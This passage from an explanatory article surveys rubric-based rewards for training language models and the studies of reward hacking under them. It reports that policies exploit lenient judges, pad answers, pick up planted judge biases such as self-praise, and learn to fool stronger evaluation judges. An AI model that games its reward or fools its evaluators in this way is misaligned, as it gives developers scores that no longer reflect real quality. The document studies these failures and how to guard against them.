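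If the rubric has a single criterion that a program checks exactly, the formula gives the same reward as an ordinary verifier. Gunjal and colleagues therefore describe RLVR as a special case of their method. The arithmetic carries over to rubrics, but a language model now judges whether each criterion is met.

### Four ways to build the reward

Gunjal's team wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Compared with a policy trained on a judge's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric, the best rubric method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% may reflect its biases as a grader. The gain on GPQA-Diamond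 is smaller but more trustworthy, since that test has an answer key.

Another experiment, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, helps to separate the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
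| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 points, and the two together add 12. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial when a model writes the rubric. But when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without references, the policy reached 34.2, so using a better model to write them recovered about half of the loss.

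Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, remove the judge from training altogether. Their method, RLVRR, has a language model prepare checks from reference answers in advance. It picks out the key points of each reference and a few short keywords for each point, and it writes small programs that test style, such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary code computes the reward, which is the average of a content score and a style score. For each key point, the content score is

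$$\frac{\text{length of the longest shared keyword sequence}}{\text{length of the longer keyword list}}$$

Suppose the reference contains "partial correction", "150 mEq" and "four hours" in that order. An answer that uses all three but puts "partial correction" last has only two in the right order, so it scores 2/3. The checks are exact, but they measure only a proxy for quality. The sentence "150 mEq over four hours is a partial correction and far too little" would also score 2/3.

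RLVRR used only 0.71% more compute than training with random rewards. Over five open-ended benchmarks, it averaged 31.1 with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 28.8 for a reward model and 28.3 for a rubric judge. With the 7B model, the averages were 39.8, 37.3 and 37.2. About three quarters or more of the advantage over the reward model comes from two tests of instruction following, where checks on length and format should help most. RLVRR also beat supervised training on ten times as much data by only 0.6 and 1.3 points, though the paper describes the improvement as substantial.

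A third design turns the open-ended task into a multiple-choice question. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 pairs of responses from preference data sets, showed the policy both responses in random order, and asked which was better. A program checked whether the policy had chosen the preferred one. Policies trained only on such questions began to write very short responses, so the researchers added a small amount of ordinary reward-model training.

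Compared with training on a reward model alone, this raised the average score across seven benchmarks by 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, by 2.30 for an 8-billion-parameter one, and by 0.50 for a model without reasoning training. The extra preference labels alone don't explain the largest gain, since DPO on the same pairs scored 7 points lower. The method trains the policy to judge, and the benefit depends on that skill carrying over to writing.

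The program checks answers exactly, but the answer key is still a preference label. Recasting the task therefore removes the judge's errors from most of the training, but not the raters' errors and disagreements.

RLBFF (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, ICLR 2026) starts from human comments on responses. A language model extracts principles from each comment and gives each a yes-or-no verdict, such as yes for accurate information or no for readable code. A reward model then learns to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. The paper reports that such models did better than Bradley–Terry models trained on comparable data, and scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better response. Users can also choose which principle to score a response on, which a single preference score doesn't allow. Because the principles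 come from what people mentioned, the data doesn't include flaws that no commenter noticed.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits or misstates something important. The bicarbonate example can show both errors.

The fourth criterion in the table has two parts, the steps to 780 mEq and the lower dose. Answer A includes only the first. If a lenient judge accepts that, A's reward rises from 0.38 to 0.51, and the dangerous answer scores higher than the safe one. A more careful judge scores the safe answer higher.

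Suppose two longer answers meet every criterion except the optional one about the base deficit. One is then padded with a paragraph of general remarks that happens to meet that criterion but also makes a false claim about potassium. No criterion covers potassium, so a perfect judge scores the padded answer higher by 0.3/5.3, or about 0.06. A judge that made random errors with *J* = 0.5 would give it an expected lead of half that, about 0.03, so replacing this judge with a perfect one would double the worse answer's lead.

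In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains.

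Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud's team measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. Under the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The share of wrong credits could have risen because real progress slowed, without wrong credits becoming more common. If an interval brings 20 sound credits and 13 wrong ones, 39% are wrong. If a later interval brings 7 sound credits and the same 13 wrong ones, 65% are wrong. Other results are stronger evidence of exploitation. The weak judge's rewards kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, and the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

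The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the errors were of much the same kinds. In 36% of cases the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, as with Answer A. In 35% it credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic.

Using a strong judge did not solve the second problem. The panel models preferred the trained medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared them without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

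The loss in overall quality was smaller with the strong judge than with the weak one, at 0.95 points compared with 2.26 on medical questions and 0.31 compared with 1.65 on science. The rubric-free verdicts also come from language models, and each setting had only one training run. Still, the number of incorrect claims rose along with the length of the answers, so the panel's preference for the original model was probably not just a dislike of long answers.

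Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the make-up of the rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something and only 8.6% checks for falsehoods or unwanted content. Over training, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Changing the weights would hardly help, because the other criteria would need about 88% of the weight before their 2-point fall outweighed the 14.9-point rise. The existing criteria apparently miss most of the decline, so the rubrics would need new ones.

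Pitfall criteria, which penalise mistakes, are hard to write because one can list the facts an answer should include but not every false thing it might say. In Gunjal's tests, removing these criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score, perhaps because models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

An incorrect criterion does more harm than a missing one. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Y. Zhou and colleagues in which reversing the criteria cut the policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some criteria lowered it gradually. They compare the reversed rubric to a verifier with a negative *J*.

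### How soon a policy finds a judge's bias

Policies can exploit a judge's bias toward certain wording as well as its misreadings. The empty answers that Zhao's judges wrongly accepted are an extreme case. Real judges have many such biases at once, so Wang, Hao and colleagues introduced one at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One judge scored each answer by the rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a certain format. The first judge's score served as the true reward.

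Each of the four biases was added to one run on instruction following and one on HealthBench questions. The policy, Qwen3-4B, found the bias in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It never did in the other two, probably because it hardly ever produced the feature that the bias favoured.

To find out what determined the timing, Wang's team compared how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in successful answers.

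| Instruction-following runs | Odds ratio | Steps until exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

In the HealthBench runs, onset also came earlier at higher ratios, at 68, 91 and 460 steps for ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57. If timing were unrelated to the ratio, both sets of three would fall in this order about once in 36 times, so the pattern is suggestive but rests on few runs. It fits Egashira's results on sums, where ordinary learning made a phrase more common if correct answers tended to contain it.

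A bias that the policy found late could still do harm. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1, the worst result of any run on those questions. The planted bonus was unusually large, though, since Wang and colleagues counted an answer as successful if its true score was above 0.5. A policy would presumably take longer to find a weaker bias.

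### Where the disagreement goes

Rubrics could reduce disagreement, because people who differ about which answer is better might still agree on whether an answer mentions a particular risk. HealthBench offers a test of this, since each criterion was applied to the same answer by more than one physician, usually two. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of criterion-answer pairs.

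Much of the 77.5% agreement could arise by chance, because 77% of all verdicts were "met". Two physicians who said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, is therefore only about 0.4 here. GPT-4o and people reached a kappa of 0.9 in Zhao's tests, where the judge had a reference answer to compare with.

Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity explains only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explains 15.8%. The remaining 82% depends on the particular case or on chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from slips.

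Clearer questions with more context might reduce disagreement a little. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as in clear cases, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and people who ask a chatbot about their health will often leave out details.

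People can agree on which criteria each answer meets and still disagree about which answer is better. Suppose a rubric for the necklace question has two criteria: the reply lists several factors, and it is under 100 words. Everyone agrees that the long reply meets only the first and the short reply only the second. The long reply wins if the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, but loses if they are swapped. Readers who want a checklist and readers who want a quick pointer now disagree about the weights. Whoever sets the weights decides between them, without needing to know how many people are on each side.

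In most of these training experiments, a language model wrote the criteria and set their importance. Gunjal's team found that removing the importance labels did not lower the HealthBench score, which was 38.8 without them and 37.2 with them. This is weak evidence that weights don't matter, because the benchmark scores all answers by its own fixed weights. Medical questions also depend less on taste than a choice between two necklace replies. A developer who wants the weights to reflect a population's views still has to ask people and needs a rule for combining their answers.

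### What explicit criteria make possible

The best argument for rubrics is that people can inspect their errors. Mahmoud's team could sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause because every credit belonged to a written criterion and came with the judge's explanation. A reward model that scores an answer 1.2 provides no criterion or explanation to check. A developer who finds a bad criterion can also rewrite it without collecting new preference data.

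Rubrics seem to help weaker judges especially. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges of different sizes pairs of answers, each with one that practitioners had approved and a deliberately flawed version of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest improved most. Rubrics can also supplement an exact verifier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work that uses them to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, where a verifier would accept any solution with the right final answer.

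The advantage of rubrics over an ordinary reward model is less clear. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Viswanathan and colleagues in which a checklist judge trained better policies than specialised reward models, despite being less accurate on a standard test. In the RLVRR experiments, a rubric judge did no better than a reward model at either size.

Gunjal's best-performing variant is harder to inspect than one that adds up separate verdicts. It shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one score from 1 to 10, so nobody can see how much each criterion counted. Even when a verdict is visible, it can still be hard to check. Gupta and Joshi report that on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, 18 judges had balanced accuracies of 56% to 85%, where 50% is chance.

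Developers can try to repair the rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does, or make it harder to exploit during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes the second approach by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy doesn't train on a fixed list. However, this can't add criteria that the rubric lacked to begin with.

Another option is to stop training in time, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. The signal measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

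Most of these safeguards were tested against a stronger model whose verdicts were assumed to be correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Y. Liu and colleagues in which that assumption failed. Policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger evaluation judge, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.
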